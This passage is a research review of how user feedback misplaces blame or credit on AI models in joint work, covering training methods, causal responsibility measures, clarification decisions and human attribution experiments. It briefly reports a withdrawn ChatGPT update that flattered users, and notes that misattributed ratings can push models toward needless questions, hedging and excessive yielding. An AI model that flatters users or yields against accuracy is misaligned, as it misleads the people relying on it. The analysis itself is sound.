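# Misattributed blame in user feedback when joint human-AI work fails

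## User feedback on joint work and how models are trained on it

Developers of AI models collect users' reactions (ratings, corrections, edits and repeated requests) and train later versions on them. This is called preference training, and it changes a model so that it gives more of the responses people favour and fewer of those they reject. Much of the work users react to is joint work, in which the user supplies the request, the files and the decisions along the way, and the model supplies text, code or actions. The result, a joint outcome, depends on both, but user feedback nearly always enters the data as a judgement of the model alone. A model can therefore be rated down for a result the user's own mistake spoiled, or rated up for bad work the user quietly repaired. Training on enough such ratings can push a model towards needless questions, hedged answers and too much yielding to the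 user.

For example, a developer who runs an online shop is working with a coding agent, a model that can open and edit files and run commands. The developer wants the checkout page to round sales tax to the nearest cent. The code for that page is in `checkout.py`, but the developer misremembers and asks the agent to add the rounding to `ledger.py`, which keeps the accounts and needs the unrounded figures. The agent makes exactly the edit requested. On the next run, the accounts no longer add up, the program stops with an error, and the developer clicks thumbs-down.

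This is a user-caused failure, meaning a bad joint outcome that a better request, input or decision by the user would have prevented, even if the model had acted the same way. The thumbs-down is false blame, meaning negative feedback on the model for a user-caused failure. Whether a careful agent would have noticed the mistake and asked depends on what the agent could see, and settling that takes a proper test of cause. This example assumes that nothing in the files or the conversation hinted at the mistake.

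In the reverse case, the developer names the right file, but the agent's edit mishandles refunds, and the developer spots the bug and fixes it by hand. The shop runs, and the pleased developer clicks thumbs-up. That feedback wrongly credits the model for a result that depended on the developer's fix.

| Who caused the outcome | Who receives the rating | Bad outcome | Good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
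| Model | Model | Deserved blame | Earned credit |
| User | Model | **False blame** | **False credit** |
| Model | User | The user thinks "I must have put it badly" and spares the model | The user takes the credit for the model's work |
| User | User | The user admits the slip and spares the model | The user takes credit for the rescue |

Chat products don't ask users to rate themselves, so the cases in the lower two rows leave little trace beyond silence or a message such as "sorry, wrong file". The cases in the upper two rows produce the ratings, but a rating alone doesn't show which of those two rows it belongs to. OpenAI writes in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a post-mortem on a ChatGPT update it withdrew for flattering users, that a thumbs-down "usually means something went wrong". That is probably true, but it doesn't establish who was at fault.

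*ChatBench* (2025) examined conversations in which people ended up with wrong answers to test questions that the same model had answered correctly in all 50 solo attempts. For GPT-4o, there were over 300 such conversations. The model gave the right answer in 36% of them, no clear answer in 43%, and a wrong answer in 21%. In 69% of the conversations, the person's first real prompt was not a close copy of the test question. GPT-4o is now an old model, but the split is still instructive. A thumbs-down in the 36% would wrongly blame the model, while the remainder would need a closer look, since a loose prompt and a weak reply may both have contributed.

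### What each kind of feedback observes

In *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) sort feedback along nine dimensions. One is whether the person gives it deliberately, by pressing a button, or the developer has to infer it from behaviour and tone. Another is whether it covers a single step, a stretch of steps, or a whole episode of work. They also point out that a person may rate a whole episode while reacting to one salient part of it, which in the shop is the crash.

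| Kind of feedback | In the shop example | What it mainly observes |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down | A click after the crash | Officially the response; often the outcome or the user's mood |
| Stars | Two out of five for the session | The outcome as a whole, coloured by mood |
| Written correction | "The rounding belongs in `checkout.py`" | The response, with some content on what should change |
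| Rephrasing | The same request with another file name | The gap between the response and what the user wanted |
| Edits | The developer rewrites a line of the agent's code | The response, line by line |
| Whether code is kept | The developer removes the change before saving the project | The outcome, mixed with any change of plan |
| Abandonment | The developer closes the window | Perhaps the mood; perhaps only that the work was over |

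Rating buttons provide the most direct of these signals and also the rarest. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) analyzed nine weeks of logs from 372 Google developers using an in-house coding assistant. The developers gave a thumbs up or down on about 200 of some 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. Metz and colleagues advise taking this selectivity into account, because people tend to give unprompted ratings to very good or very bad responses. A crash is therefore more likely to be rated than a routine correct edit.

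Nam and colleagues then had a language model grade the tone of each follow-up prompt. This yielded a signal on about 8% of turns, with roughly seven negative signals for every positive one. They acknowledge that the grades reflect what the user perceived, so a developer may be annoyed by a correct answer they did not understand or happy with a subtly wrong one. They also note that personality and stress affect how users word their prompts.

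The timing of thumbs ratings also distorts them. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on chat models that Meta runs in production, says that users often leave an early clarifying question unrated and rate the final concrete answer instead. A model that predicts thumbs then scores wordy answers above questions, even though the question may have made the answer possible. Users also tend to click thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when they are saying thank you and good night. The models trained on these signals relied too much on the sentiment of earlier turns and too little on the quality of the last reply.

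A signal can predict user behaviour very well and still mostly reflect mood. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a model that predicts how often users will react to a reply with "Love". Across ten past updates of a chat model, its predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the live rate. According to the paper, however, the signal would mainly capture positive tone if used alone.

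What users do with the work is in one sense harder evidence than what they say about it, because code is either kept or removed. *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real sessions with coding agents, found that only about 60% of the code the agents wrote survived into the versions that users committed to their projects. The rest was not necessarily bad, since users change their minds and some of them asked for the wrong thing. Companies already train on such reactions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* describes how Cursor turns user responses into rewards for its coding agent, Composer, and can ship a new version every five hours. The measures it reports when comparing versions include whether the agent's edits persist in the codebase and whether the user sends a dissatisfied follow-up. The shop developer would remove the edit from `ledger.py` and send an annoyed reply, so both measures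 would count against the agent.

Rephrasings and written corrections carry the most content. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) divide negative feedback in chat into rephrasing, pointing out an error with a correction, pointing one out without a correction, and asking for clarification. They observe that requests are often ambiguous or incomplete. In one of their examples, a user sees a plot and asks for a label on the y-axis. This counts as negative feedback, though the first request may never have mentioned labels. They also checked whether poor prompts might explain complaints. On a site where visitors compare models, the prompts that drew complaints scored slightly worse for quality than random ones, but there was no such difference in a collection of more everyday conversations. Poor prompts are therefore at most a plausible cause of complaints in some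 settings.

User feedback can still be useful. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) deliberately damaged good answers, for instance by swapping cause and effect or deleting a crucial detail, and asked models to revise them with and without feedback on the fault. A small model repaired 42.7% of the answers without feedback and 77.9% with it; a large one went from 86.3% to 95.6%. This is good evidence that feedback helps when the fault lies in the response, which was always the case in these tests because the researchers had put it there.

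### From a reaction to a change in the model

Human ratings are too scarce to cover every answer a model writes during training, so developers often train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the rating a response would get. Its scores then guide the first model's training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) explains that developers usually build a reward model by adding a small component to a language model. This component converts the model's internal state at the end of a response into one number.

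The data for this mostly consist of comparisons. A person sees two answers to the same prompt and picks one. To get from picks to scores, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for the outcome of paired contests:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\left(r(x,\,y_1)\; -\; r(x,\,y_2)\right)}}$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y*₁ and *y*₂ are the two answers, and *r*(*x*, *y*) is the score that the reward model gives to answer *y* for prompt *x*. The left side is the probability that a person prefers *y*₁ to *y*₂, and *e* is the constant, about 2.718. Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A one-point lead for *y*₁ gives 73%, and a three-point lead gives 95%. Training adjusts the scores until the formula assigns high probability to the choices people made.

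Lambert stresses that only the difference between the two answers' scores counts, so adding the same amount to both changes nothing. If the developer's request names the wrong file and this lowers both scores equally, the effect drops out of the comparison. This only partly prevents misplaced blame, because people usually compare two texts before running either and may never learn that the request was bad. Lambert also notes that the preferred answer only has to beat the alternative shown, so both may be wrong.

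Live products mostly collect a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single answer. *KTO* (Ethayarajh et al., 2024) proposes Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which trains directly on these labels. It makes a thumbs-up answer more probable than it was under a frozen reference copy of the model and a thumbs-down answer less probable, and the developer can weight the two kinds of label differently. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026) discusses it alongside a related method, Binary Classifier Optimization, which treats the task as sorting answers into good and bad and uses the model's shift away from the reference copy as the score. Each training record holds a prompt, a response and a label. In the shop example, these are a request to edit `ledger.py`, a faithful edit of `ledger.py`, and a thumbs-down. The update makes faithful edits after such requests a little less likely, and there is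 no second answer to cancel out the effect of the bad request.

The last route is reinforcement learning, which can use a reward model's scores or signals directly from users. The model answers a prompt, the answer receives a score, and the training program changes the model's parameters. Lambert breaks this change into two factors, the direction that would make the answer more likely and a number for how good the answer was. A positive number makes the answer more likely in future, and a negative number makes it less likely.

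One common method of computing that number has the model write several answers to the same prompt, then subtracts from each answer's score the average score of the others. This removes the effect of a hard or faulty prompt, much as a paired comparison does. A live user normally sees only one answer, so there are no other scores to average. This method and some others also apply a single number to every token (a word or piece of a word) in the response. If one thumbs-down becomes the score for a response with forty sound steps and one poor one, training applies the same number to all forty-one. Working out how much each action or party contributed to an outcome is called credit assignment. These methods leave that problem unsolved even among the steps of the response, before the user's contribution is considered.

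How much harm a misplaced rating can do depends on the other signals used in training. OpenAI combines several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and their relative weights affect how the model behaves. The update it withdrew had added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main signal that limited flattery.

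### Random noise and differences of taste

Ratings can also differ from the quality of a response for two other reasons, and developers have better tools against both. The simpler one is noise, such as a misclick or a hurried reading. The Bradley-Terry formula allows for it. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) explains that the formula's S-shaped curve, which turns a score difference into a probability, is an assumption about random error in comparisons. Suppose one kind of answer deserves a thumbs-up from 80% of users and another from 60%, and every user hits the wrong button one time in ten. The observed rates will be about 74% and 58%. The gap shrinks, but the order stays the same, and more ratings make both figures more precise.

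Misattribution biases ratings in one direction. Suppose that one in five faithful edits follows a mistaken request, and that the user marks down every one of them. Faithful editing can then appear as much as 20 points worse than it is, and collecting more ratings won't correct the error. If another kind of answer avoids the penalty, it can be ranked above faithful editing even when it is worse. Metz and colleagues distinguish precision, which is whether the same person gives the same rating again, from unbiasedness, which is whether ratings are free of systematic error. They note that bias is hard to measure when human feedback is the only source of reward.

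Differences in taste are a separate problem, because nobody has made a mistake. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that preference labels are judgments made under instructions, time pressure and a cultural context, and that two reasonable people may disagree. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that when people want different things, no finite set of pairwise choices can recover the underlying mix of preferences; recovering it requires rankings of three or more answers.

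Don-Yehiya and colleagues tried to filter personal taste out of user feedback in real conversations. In their example, a user asks for a pasta recipe and later says that it should be vegan. They had a model judge whether each piece of feedback should apply to every future user with the same question, and it judged that 47.9% should. A human checker agreed with 86.1% of a sample of these judgments.

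The pasta case also shows how taste can lead to misattribution. Wanting a vegan dish is a matter of taste, but marking down the first recipe for not being vegan when nobody had asked for that is false blame, since a fuller request would have prevented the problem. The filter would catch this complaint, because most people who ask for pasta do not need it to be vegan. It would probably let the shop developer's complaint through, because anyone would object to an edit that stops the program from running.

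## Deciding whose error caused a failure

Judging whether the shop developer's thumbs-down was fair means finding out what caused the crash and who could have prevented it. Researchers call this kind of inquiry failure attribution: identifying the party, component or step whose error caused a failure. An assessor who has a record of the conversation can do it in four steps:

1. Write down what each party knew, or could easily have looked up, at every step.
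2. Find the first error, meaning the first step that was wrong given that knowledge.
3. Ask whether the outcome would have been different without the error, with everything else unchanged. Lawyers call this the but-for test.
4. Ask whether the other party could have caught the error in time, and what catching it would have cost.

In the shop example, the first error is the wrong file name, which the developer could have checked. If the developer had written `checkout.py`, the agent would have followed the instruction in the same way and made a working change, so the wrong name was a but-for cause of the crash. The agent had no evidence of the mistake and could not have caught it, so the thumbs-down is entirely false blame.

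Now suppose `ledger.py` opens with a comment saying its figures must stay unrounded, and the agent reads the comment but makes the edit anyway. The first error is the same as before, but either a better request or a more careful agent would have prevented the crash. The failure is still user-caused by definition. However, the rating is only partly unfair, so the assessor needs a way to divide the fault.

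*A Taxonomy of Prompt Defects in LLM Systems* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives useful names for the errors a request can contain, including ambiguous instructions ("Make it better"), missing constraints, conflicting instructions, false statements of fact and missing context. But a label alone doesn't show who was at fault, because the list also includes instructions that the model forgets late in a session. For example, a user may clearly ask for tests in one framework, and the model later writes them in another.

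### Cause, responsibility and blame

The but-for test gives the wrong answer when two errors were each enough to cause the failure. Suppose the developer names the wrong file and the agent leaves out a closing bracket, and either error alone would crash the program. Correcting only one of them would not prevent the crash, so by the but-for test, neither error caused it.

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, get round this by letting the assessor change other facts first. Roughly, an error is a cause if the outcome would have depended on it in some variation of the circumstances. Its degree of responsibility is

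$$\frac{1}{N+1}$$

where *N* is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on the error. In an election won 11–0, five other voters have to switch before any one vote decides the result, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. In a 6–5 win, each winning voter's is 1. The missing bracket becomes decisive once the developer names the right file. That is one change, so the bracket gets 1/2, and by the same reasoning so does the file name.

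In the version with the warning comment, the crash required both the wrong name and the careless edit, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) gives the same figures for a forest fire with two possible causes, lightning and an arsonist's match. Each gets 1/2 if either would have been enough, and 1 if the fire required both.

These figures measure how close the outcome came to depending on one particular error. They are not shares of a whole, since they add up to 1 in one case and 2 in the other. A low figure is a sign that correcting that error alone would not have helped. Halpern concedes that the measure is naive and discusses versions that weight the changes differently. Still, the measure matches ordinary judgment fairly well. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review of research on how people explain events, describes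 experiments in which it predicted participants' judgments better than a simple but-for model.

Responsibility depends on the actual facts, while blame depends on what a party could know before acting. Chockler and Halpern define the degree of blame as the expected degree of responsibility, which is the average of the party's responsibility across the situations it had reason to think possible, weighted by their probability. In one of their examples, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner. Only one has live bullets, and none of them knows who. The marksman with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

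Suppose a sensible agent would have estimated a 2% chance that the developer had named the wrong file and that editing it would cause a crash. The edit is decisive for the crash in those cases and harmless in the rest, so the agent's degree of blame is 0.02. If the agent could see the warning comment, the chance might be 80% and the degree of blame 0.8.

The degree of blame depends on whose knowledge the assessor uses. Chockler and Halpern describe a doctor who prescribes a drug that kills a patient with high blood pressure. If the doctor didn't know about the side effect, the degree of blame is zero by the doctor's own beliefs. A lawyer could still argue that the risk was well documented and that the doctor should have checked. A model should plausibly have known what was in the conversation and the files it opened, and what any routine checks for the job would have shown. If the assessor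 counted only what the model took in, a model that skipped the first line of a file would be excused. Counting what everyone knew after the failure would punish it for lacking hindsight.

The but-for test can also identify too many causes. If the developer had never asked for rounding, nothing would have crashed, but asking for a feature is not an error. Halpern deals with this by comparing events only with alternatives that are at least as normal, where "normal" can mean frequent, conventional or in line with a rule. The same idea applies when a later, deliberate act replaces an earlier mistake as the cause. If Anne carelessly spills petrol and Bob maliciously throws a cigarette into it, the law does not treat Anne as a cause of the fire. Similarly, if an agent reports a bug in its own work and the developer knowingly releases it, the developer then bears most of the fault. Halpern warns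 that someone free to choose what counts as normal can rule out any cause. Assessors should therefore decide what counts as normal before they look at the cases.

Psychologists who study how people assign blame use a longer list of conditions. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (Yu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) uses five: intention, freedom from pressure, foreknowledge, the ability to prevent the outcome, and a duty to prevent it. The study tested 32 language models on 7,639 questions about responsibility and blame. Their answers only partly matched human judgments, though larger models came closer. Anyone who uses a language model to decide who caused a failure needs to check its judgments against people's.

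### Replaying a task to split the loss

When both parties contributed, the assessor can measure how much each error mattered by counterfactual replay, which means running the task again with one party's contribution changed and the rest held fixed. Suppose that many replays of a task give these success rates (the figures are invented):

| | Good answer | Poor answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Good request** | 90% | 40% |
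| **Poor request** | 50% | 20% |

The actual conversation had a poor request and a poor answer, so its chance of success was 20% when it could have been 90%. The loss to explain is 70 percentage points.

A but-for test repairs one error at a time. Repairing only the request raises the success rate from 20% to 40%, and repairing only the answer raises it to 50%. These gains of 20 and 30 points add up to 50, but repairing both errors raises success by 70 points, so 20 points are left unexplained. Starting with two good contributions and spoiling one at a time overcounts instead. A poor request lowers success by 40 points and a poor answer lowers it by 50, which adds up to 90, or 20 too many.

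The totals are off because the user's and the AI's contributions interact. A good request adds 40 points when a good answer follows it and 20 when a poor one does. Neither party alone accounts for the 20-point difference, and a test that changes one contribution at a time either leaves it out or counts it twice.

The Shapley value, a method from the theory of cooperative games, averages over the possible orders of repair. If the request comes first, success goes from 20% to 40% to 90%, so the request accounts for 20 points and the answer for 50. If the answer comes first, success goes from 20% to 50% to 90%, so the answer accounts for 30 points and the request for 40. The averages are:

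$$\text{request: } \frac{20+40}{2}=30 \qquad\qquad \text{answer: } \frac{50+30}{2}=40$$

These shares add up to 70. In *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021) compare the Shapley value with other ways of dividing a loss among agents that act together. They restate a known proof that only the Shapley value meets three conditions at once: the shares add up to exactly the whole loss, equal contributors get equal blame, and an agent's blame depends only on what its own improvement would add, never falling when that amount rises. They also show that if each agent is blamed for the loss that correcting it alone would prevent, the shares can exceed the total loss. In the shop task, this would happen if repairing either contribution alone restored the full 90%. Each party would then get 70 points of blame for a 70-point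 loss, while the Shapley value would give each 35.

Triantafyllou and colleagues show that, under this method, an agent can receive more blame after improving its conduct, even if everyone else's conduct stays the same. This is a problem for anyone who wants to base rewards on these shares of blame. Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, object that agents who contribute more to a task may receive more of the blame, which does not fit most people's idea of responsibility in joint work.

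The split also depends on what counts as a good answer. A good answer should be what a careful model would have done with the same request and the same knowledge. In the original shop example, the agent's edit already met this standard, so replacing it with a good one changes nothing, and the whole loss is due to the request. If the assessor instead compares the edit with one that required information the agent didn't have, the agent gets a share of the blame it doesn't deserve.

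### When the model should have asked

Underspecified requests are the hardest case, because the user has said nothing false and the model has to guess, search or ask. If a question would have prevented the failure, the incomplete request and the unasked question are both but-for causes. Deciding whose error it was then depends on whether a careful model would have asked.

Researchers usually answer by weighing what a question would gain against what it would cost the user. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) traces the idea to older work on interactive software, including Eric Horvitz's principle of using dialogue to resolve key uncertainties while taking its cost into account. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) proposes that people ask when their best available action risks a large loss compared with what they could do if fully informed. In the simplest case,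 where the answer would settle the matter, a model should ask if

$$p \times L > c$$

Here *p* is the chance that the model's best guess is wrong, *L* is the loss that an answer would prevent, and *c* is the burden on the user of reading and answering the question.

Suppose the developer asks for rounding without naming a file, and the agent has a 20% chance of choosing the wrong one. If a wrong edit would waste an hour of the developer's time and a question would take three minutes, the agent should ask, because asking saves twelve minutes on average. If the developer would spot the wrong edit at once and undo it in five minutes, asking saves only one minute on average, so the agent should go ahead. It should also go ahead if a wrong edit would waste an hour but the chance of one is only 2%, because asking then saves just over a minute on average. An agent that goes ahead and guesses wrong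 is at fault only in the first case, although the developer may be just as annoyed in all three.

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built this comparison into an assistant called REVOIR. It lists possible meanings of a request and weights them by plausibility, then simulates the user's answer to a question and estimates how much that answer would improve its next action. It asks only if the expected improvement outweighs the drawbacks of asking. On a test of planning household tasks, it satisfied 56–59% of the user's preferences, against 44% for a model trained to ask for clarification, and it asked about a fifth as many questions as that model. It also beat an assistant that always asked by around 6%.

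When users could easily correct an answer afterwards, REVOIR often found that a question from the model added nothing. Another language model simulated the users, so the exact figures may not apply to people. In the same experiments, ordinary reasoning models asked less as their reasoning effort increased, which is a reason not to take a model's silence as evidence that a question wasn't worth asking.

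The model may also be able to find the answer itself. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) treats the user's attention as a resource shared by several tasks, so searching for a missing fact on one task leaves the user free to help with another. It cites findings that the value of a clarification depends on what is missing and how far the work has progressed. An assessor should therefore count a question as unnecessary if the files held the answer, and should judge its value at the point when the model could have asked it.

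Schölkopf and Jin offer a stricter rule for systems in which an AI can pass a decision to a person. If the person alone would have got it right, the AI and whoever designed its referral mechanism are responsible. If the person would also have failed, the AI and the designer are still responsible unless the AI referred the case. Schölkopf and Jin defend this because they think an AI should always consider whether asking might help. That seems fair where a referral looked worthwhile beforehand, but applied to grading models in general, it would penalise them for acting on clear requests when the result happened to be bad.

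### Medical advice with real users

In a medical trial at Oxford, Bean and colleagues tested how well language models identified conditions from written case descriptions and from members of the public describing the cases. Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) report in *SymptomAI* that accuracy fell from 94.5% with the written descriptions to 34.5% with the public, which they attribute largely to users giving incomplete or misleading information.

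Users' omissions are therefore the likely first error in many of these conversations, but they don't necessarily account for all 60 points, because the comparison changes the model's job as well as its information. A model given a written case only has to diagnose it, while a model talking to a member of the public also has to find out what the person has left out.

The SymptomAI study helps to separate the two. Breda and colleagues randomly assigned 13,917 users of a health app to one of five agents built on Google's Gemini. One agent had little instruction beyond keeping to health topics and let users guide the conversation. The other four drew out more information, either by asking standard medical questions or by continuing for a minimum number of turns. Among participants who later reported a clinician's diagnosis, these four agents were on average 27.57% more accurate than the user-guided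 one. Accuracy was 77.51% with standard questions and 72.07% with questions the agent chose, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Because the assignment was random, the gain came from how the agents behaved, not from better-informed users. A routine interview of a few questions would therefore have corrected many of the omissions, and the model in the user-guided conversations shares the fault for those.

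The study also shows how to judge a model by the information it had. Breda and colleagues gave clinicians the same conversations and asked them to list possible diagnoses. The agents' lists were significantly more accurate than the clinicians', so the agents met a professional standard of diagnosis given what users had told them. The user-guided agent fell short in asking users questions. However, the reference diagnoses came from participants' reports of what their clinicians had said, so some may be wrong.

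### The same information in one message or in pieces

A model can also fail when it has all the information it needs. Laban and Hayashi (2025) tested this in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* by keeping the information constant and changing how it arrived. They broke each of 600 instructions into small pieces. The instructions covered six kinds of task, such as writing code, querying a database and solving school mathematics problems. One problem asks how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. The split version begins with "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?", and the numbers follow in later messages.

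Each model received the original instruction, or all the pieces in one message as a list, or at most one piece per turn from a simulated user. The tests covered 15 models:

- OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o3
- Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet
- Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro
- Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4 Scout
- DeepSeek-R1, Microsoft's Phi-4, Cohere's Command A and AI2's OLMo 2 13B

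With the list, the models kept 95.1% of their original performance, so the rewording did little harm. With one piece per turn, performance fell by 39% on average. Users had supplied everything by the end of a full conversation, so missing information cannot explain the final failures. Laban and Hayashi attribute them to four behaviors. The models answered too early based on assumptions, relied too much on their earlier wrong answers, gave too little weight to the middle of the conversation, and wrote long replies that added more assumptions.

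Many of these failures would not have happened if the user had sent a single complete message, so the user still counts as a cause under the but-for test. But people ordinarily explain what they want a bit at a time, so under Halpern's condition about normal conduct, doing so is no more an error than asking for a feature. The model made the first error when it guessed early instead of asking or waiting.

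Later studies repeated the test on newer models. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) put the pieces in a natural order, because the original study had shuffled them. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) added conversations in which the user considers a change. The table gives average success on code, database, mathematics and tool-use tasks.

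| Model | One message | In pieces | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93.0% | 59.1% | Laban and Hayashi |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.7% | 48.5% | Liu and colleagues |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Thinking | 94.7% | 60.8% | Liu and colleagues |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 95.7% | 56.3% | Chen and colleagues |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 93.0% | 63.5% | Chen and colleagues |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 95.4% | 61.5% | Chen and colleagues |

Liu and colleagues dispute that the model is at fault. They argue that an early guess is a reasonable response to training that rewards helpfulness and penalises evasive replies. They also point out that the simulated users never correct a wrong assumption, though a real user might. They conclude that the conversation lacks the necessary information and that better training alone cannot close the gap.

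Their remedy is evidence against that conclusion. They had a second model rewrite the conversation as one complete request, using general rules drawn from a few earlier failures. This raised GPT-5.2's score from 48.5% to 72.6%, recovering more than half of what it had lost. The second model got no new facts from the user, so most of what GPT-5.2 needed must already have been in the conversation.

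Chen and colleagues' results also suggest that developers can fix much of this loss of accuracy. On code, GPT-5.6 Luna fell only from 96% to 93% and DeepSeek V4 Flash from 98% to 95%. Both still lost more than half their accuracy on database tasks. Seven of the eight models in the main comparison scored between 36% and 43% on those tasks, regardless of their general ability, so part of the loss on database tasks may come from how the test works.

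The drop is common elsewhere but not universal. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found it in question answering, with and without a search system to supply documents. In *SCB* (2026), a test of speech models, GPT-4o Realtime scored 76.6% when it received the prompt in pieces, below its 81.6% when the pieces were combined in one list but above its 70.0% on the original wording. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), a study of real patients' questions, found that GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 on the opening question to 59.0 on the next. That is weaker evidence about cause, since a follow-up may be harder to answer.

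Chen and colleagues also tested what happens when a user suggests a change and then drops it, for example by asking about buying two bags instead of four and then deciding to stay with four. The task was unchanged, but accuracy fell by a further 8 points on average. In about 60% of the new errors, the final answer contained the rejected idea. These failures, too, would not have happened without the user's remark, but thinking aloud is normal and the final instruction was clear, so the fault lies with the model.

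In the multi-turn study, Laban and Hayashi ran each instruction ten times. When the instruction was given in pieces, a model's best and worst runs differed by about 50 points on average. Making the models' replies less random narrowed the gap only a little. So if an assessor replays a failed conversation with a corrected request and it succeeds once, the success may be luck. To find the cause of the failure, the assessor has to run both the original and the corrected version many times and compare the success rates.

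## How people assign blame and credit after working with an AI

When users rate a failed task, they decide on the spot who was at fault, without replaying what happened. One common pattern in such judgments is self-serving bias, the tendency to take credit for good outcomes and blame bad ones on someone or something else. If users treat AI models this way, false blame should be common and false credit rare, because people who rescue a model's work would keep the credit for themselves. Some experiments support this prediction, but in others, people hold themselves more responsible when their partner is an AI, or credit the AI for an outcome that depended on a person.

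In most of these experiments, participants read a short written scenario, called a vignette, and then say who was responsible. Many of the experiments report effect sizes as Cohen's *d*, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

### Taking the credit and blaming the machine

Moon and Nass (1998), in *Are Computers Scapegoats*, had 80 people work with a computer. They varied how closely its personality resembled the participant's, how much control the participant had, and whether the outcome was good or bad. People whose computer had a dissimilar personality blamed it more for bad outcomes, and took more of the credit for good ones, than people whose computer had a similar one. People with more control attributed both good and bad outcomes more to themselves.

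In a later study, *Do We Blame it on the Machine?*, Jia, Wu and Sundar sent 31 students on a treasure hunt with a phone app introduced as an intelligent teammate. They then told each student, at random, that they had come first or 68th out of 74 players. Winners and losers did not differ significantly in how much control they said they'd had or in how deliberately they thought the app had acted. Less sociable students did claim more control after winning, as predicted, but they saw less intention in the app after losing, which is the opposite of blaming it. This is only weak evidence against the bias, because a study of 31 people can easily miss a moderate effect and asking whether an app acted deliberately is an odd way to measure blame.

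Ren (2026), in *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance*, came closer to everyday use of a chatbot. In this experiment, 342 students each answered 24 questions that tested reasoning, reading of data and judgment of sources. One group worked alone. A second group could discuss each question with GPT-5.4. A third could do the same, but had to answer three short questions before settling on an answer, such as what would make them reject the model's recommendation. After learning whether they had been right, students rated from 1 to 7 how far the result was due to their ability, their effort, the AI's advice and the difficulty of the task. Ren combined the ratings into an index of self-serving bias:

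$$\frac{(I_{\text{right}} - E_{\text{right}}) + (E_{\text{wrong}} - I_{\text{wrong}})}{2}$$

*I* is a student's average rating for ability and effort, and *E* is the average for AI advice and task difficulty. The subscripts show whether the answers were right or wrong. A student who gives *I* = 5 and *E* = 4 after right answers, and *I* = 4 and *E* = 5 after wrong ones, scores 1. Zero means no bias, and the maximum is 6. The predicted bias appeared but was small in absolute terms, averaging 0.42 among students who simply consulted the model. Three short reflection questions halved it to 0.21 among the students who also answered them (*d* = 0.41).

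Some of the students' blame of the AI was also fair. Those who consulted the model without reflecting got 27.6% of the questions wrong. The model's final recommendation was wrong about a third of the time, and these students accepted 62.4% of those wrong recommendations. That accounts for wrong answers on 21% of all questions, or roughly three-quarters of their errors. However, some of the paper's figures are inconsistent. With that many accepted errors and a final accuracy of 72.4%, the students' answers must have matched the model's on at least 80% of questions, but the paper reports 59%. Someone should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on the exact size of the bias.

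People also disown failures they only imagine. In *Users taking the blame?*, Meyer, Schwede and colleagues (2023) asked 325 people to picture a robot at a doctor's office that either gave them a diagnosis or said it couldn't. On a seven-point scale, participants rated their own responsibility at 3.95 after a success and 2.61 after a failure. In a second experiment, 249 people imagined a robot recommending a treatment, and the ratings were 3.65 after a success and 2.07 after a failure. Since the participants had done nothing wrong, disowning the failure was reasonable, but claiming part of the success is harder to justify.

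Participants in the second experiment also rated the responsibility of the robot and of the medical practice that used it. The extra blame after a failure went mainly to the practice, whose rating was 4.61 after a success and 5.66 after a failure. The robot's rating was 4.63 after a success and 5.03 after a failure, a difference that was not statistically significant.

In one experiment, the bias disappeared when the partner was a machine. Coutts, Gerhards and Murad (2024), in *What to Blame?*, gave 426 students a quiz and paired each of them with another student or a virtual robot. The students received feedback on the team's performance and used it to judge themselves and their partner. Those with a human partner gave more weight to good news than to bad, while those with a robot weighed both about equally and ended up with more accurate beliefs about their own performance.

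### Excusing oneself when an AI was involved

*Responsibility gaps and self-interest bias* (Dong and Bocian, 2024) provides the clearest evidence that people use an AI as an excuse. Dong and Bocian ran three experiments with 1,259 people in total and preregistered them, publishing their hypotheses and planned analyses in advance.

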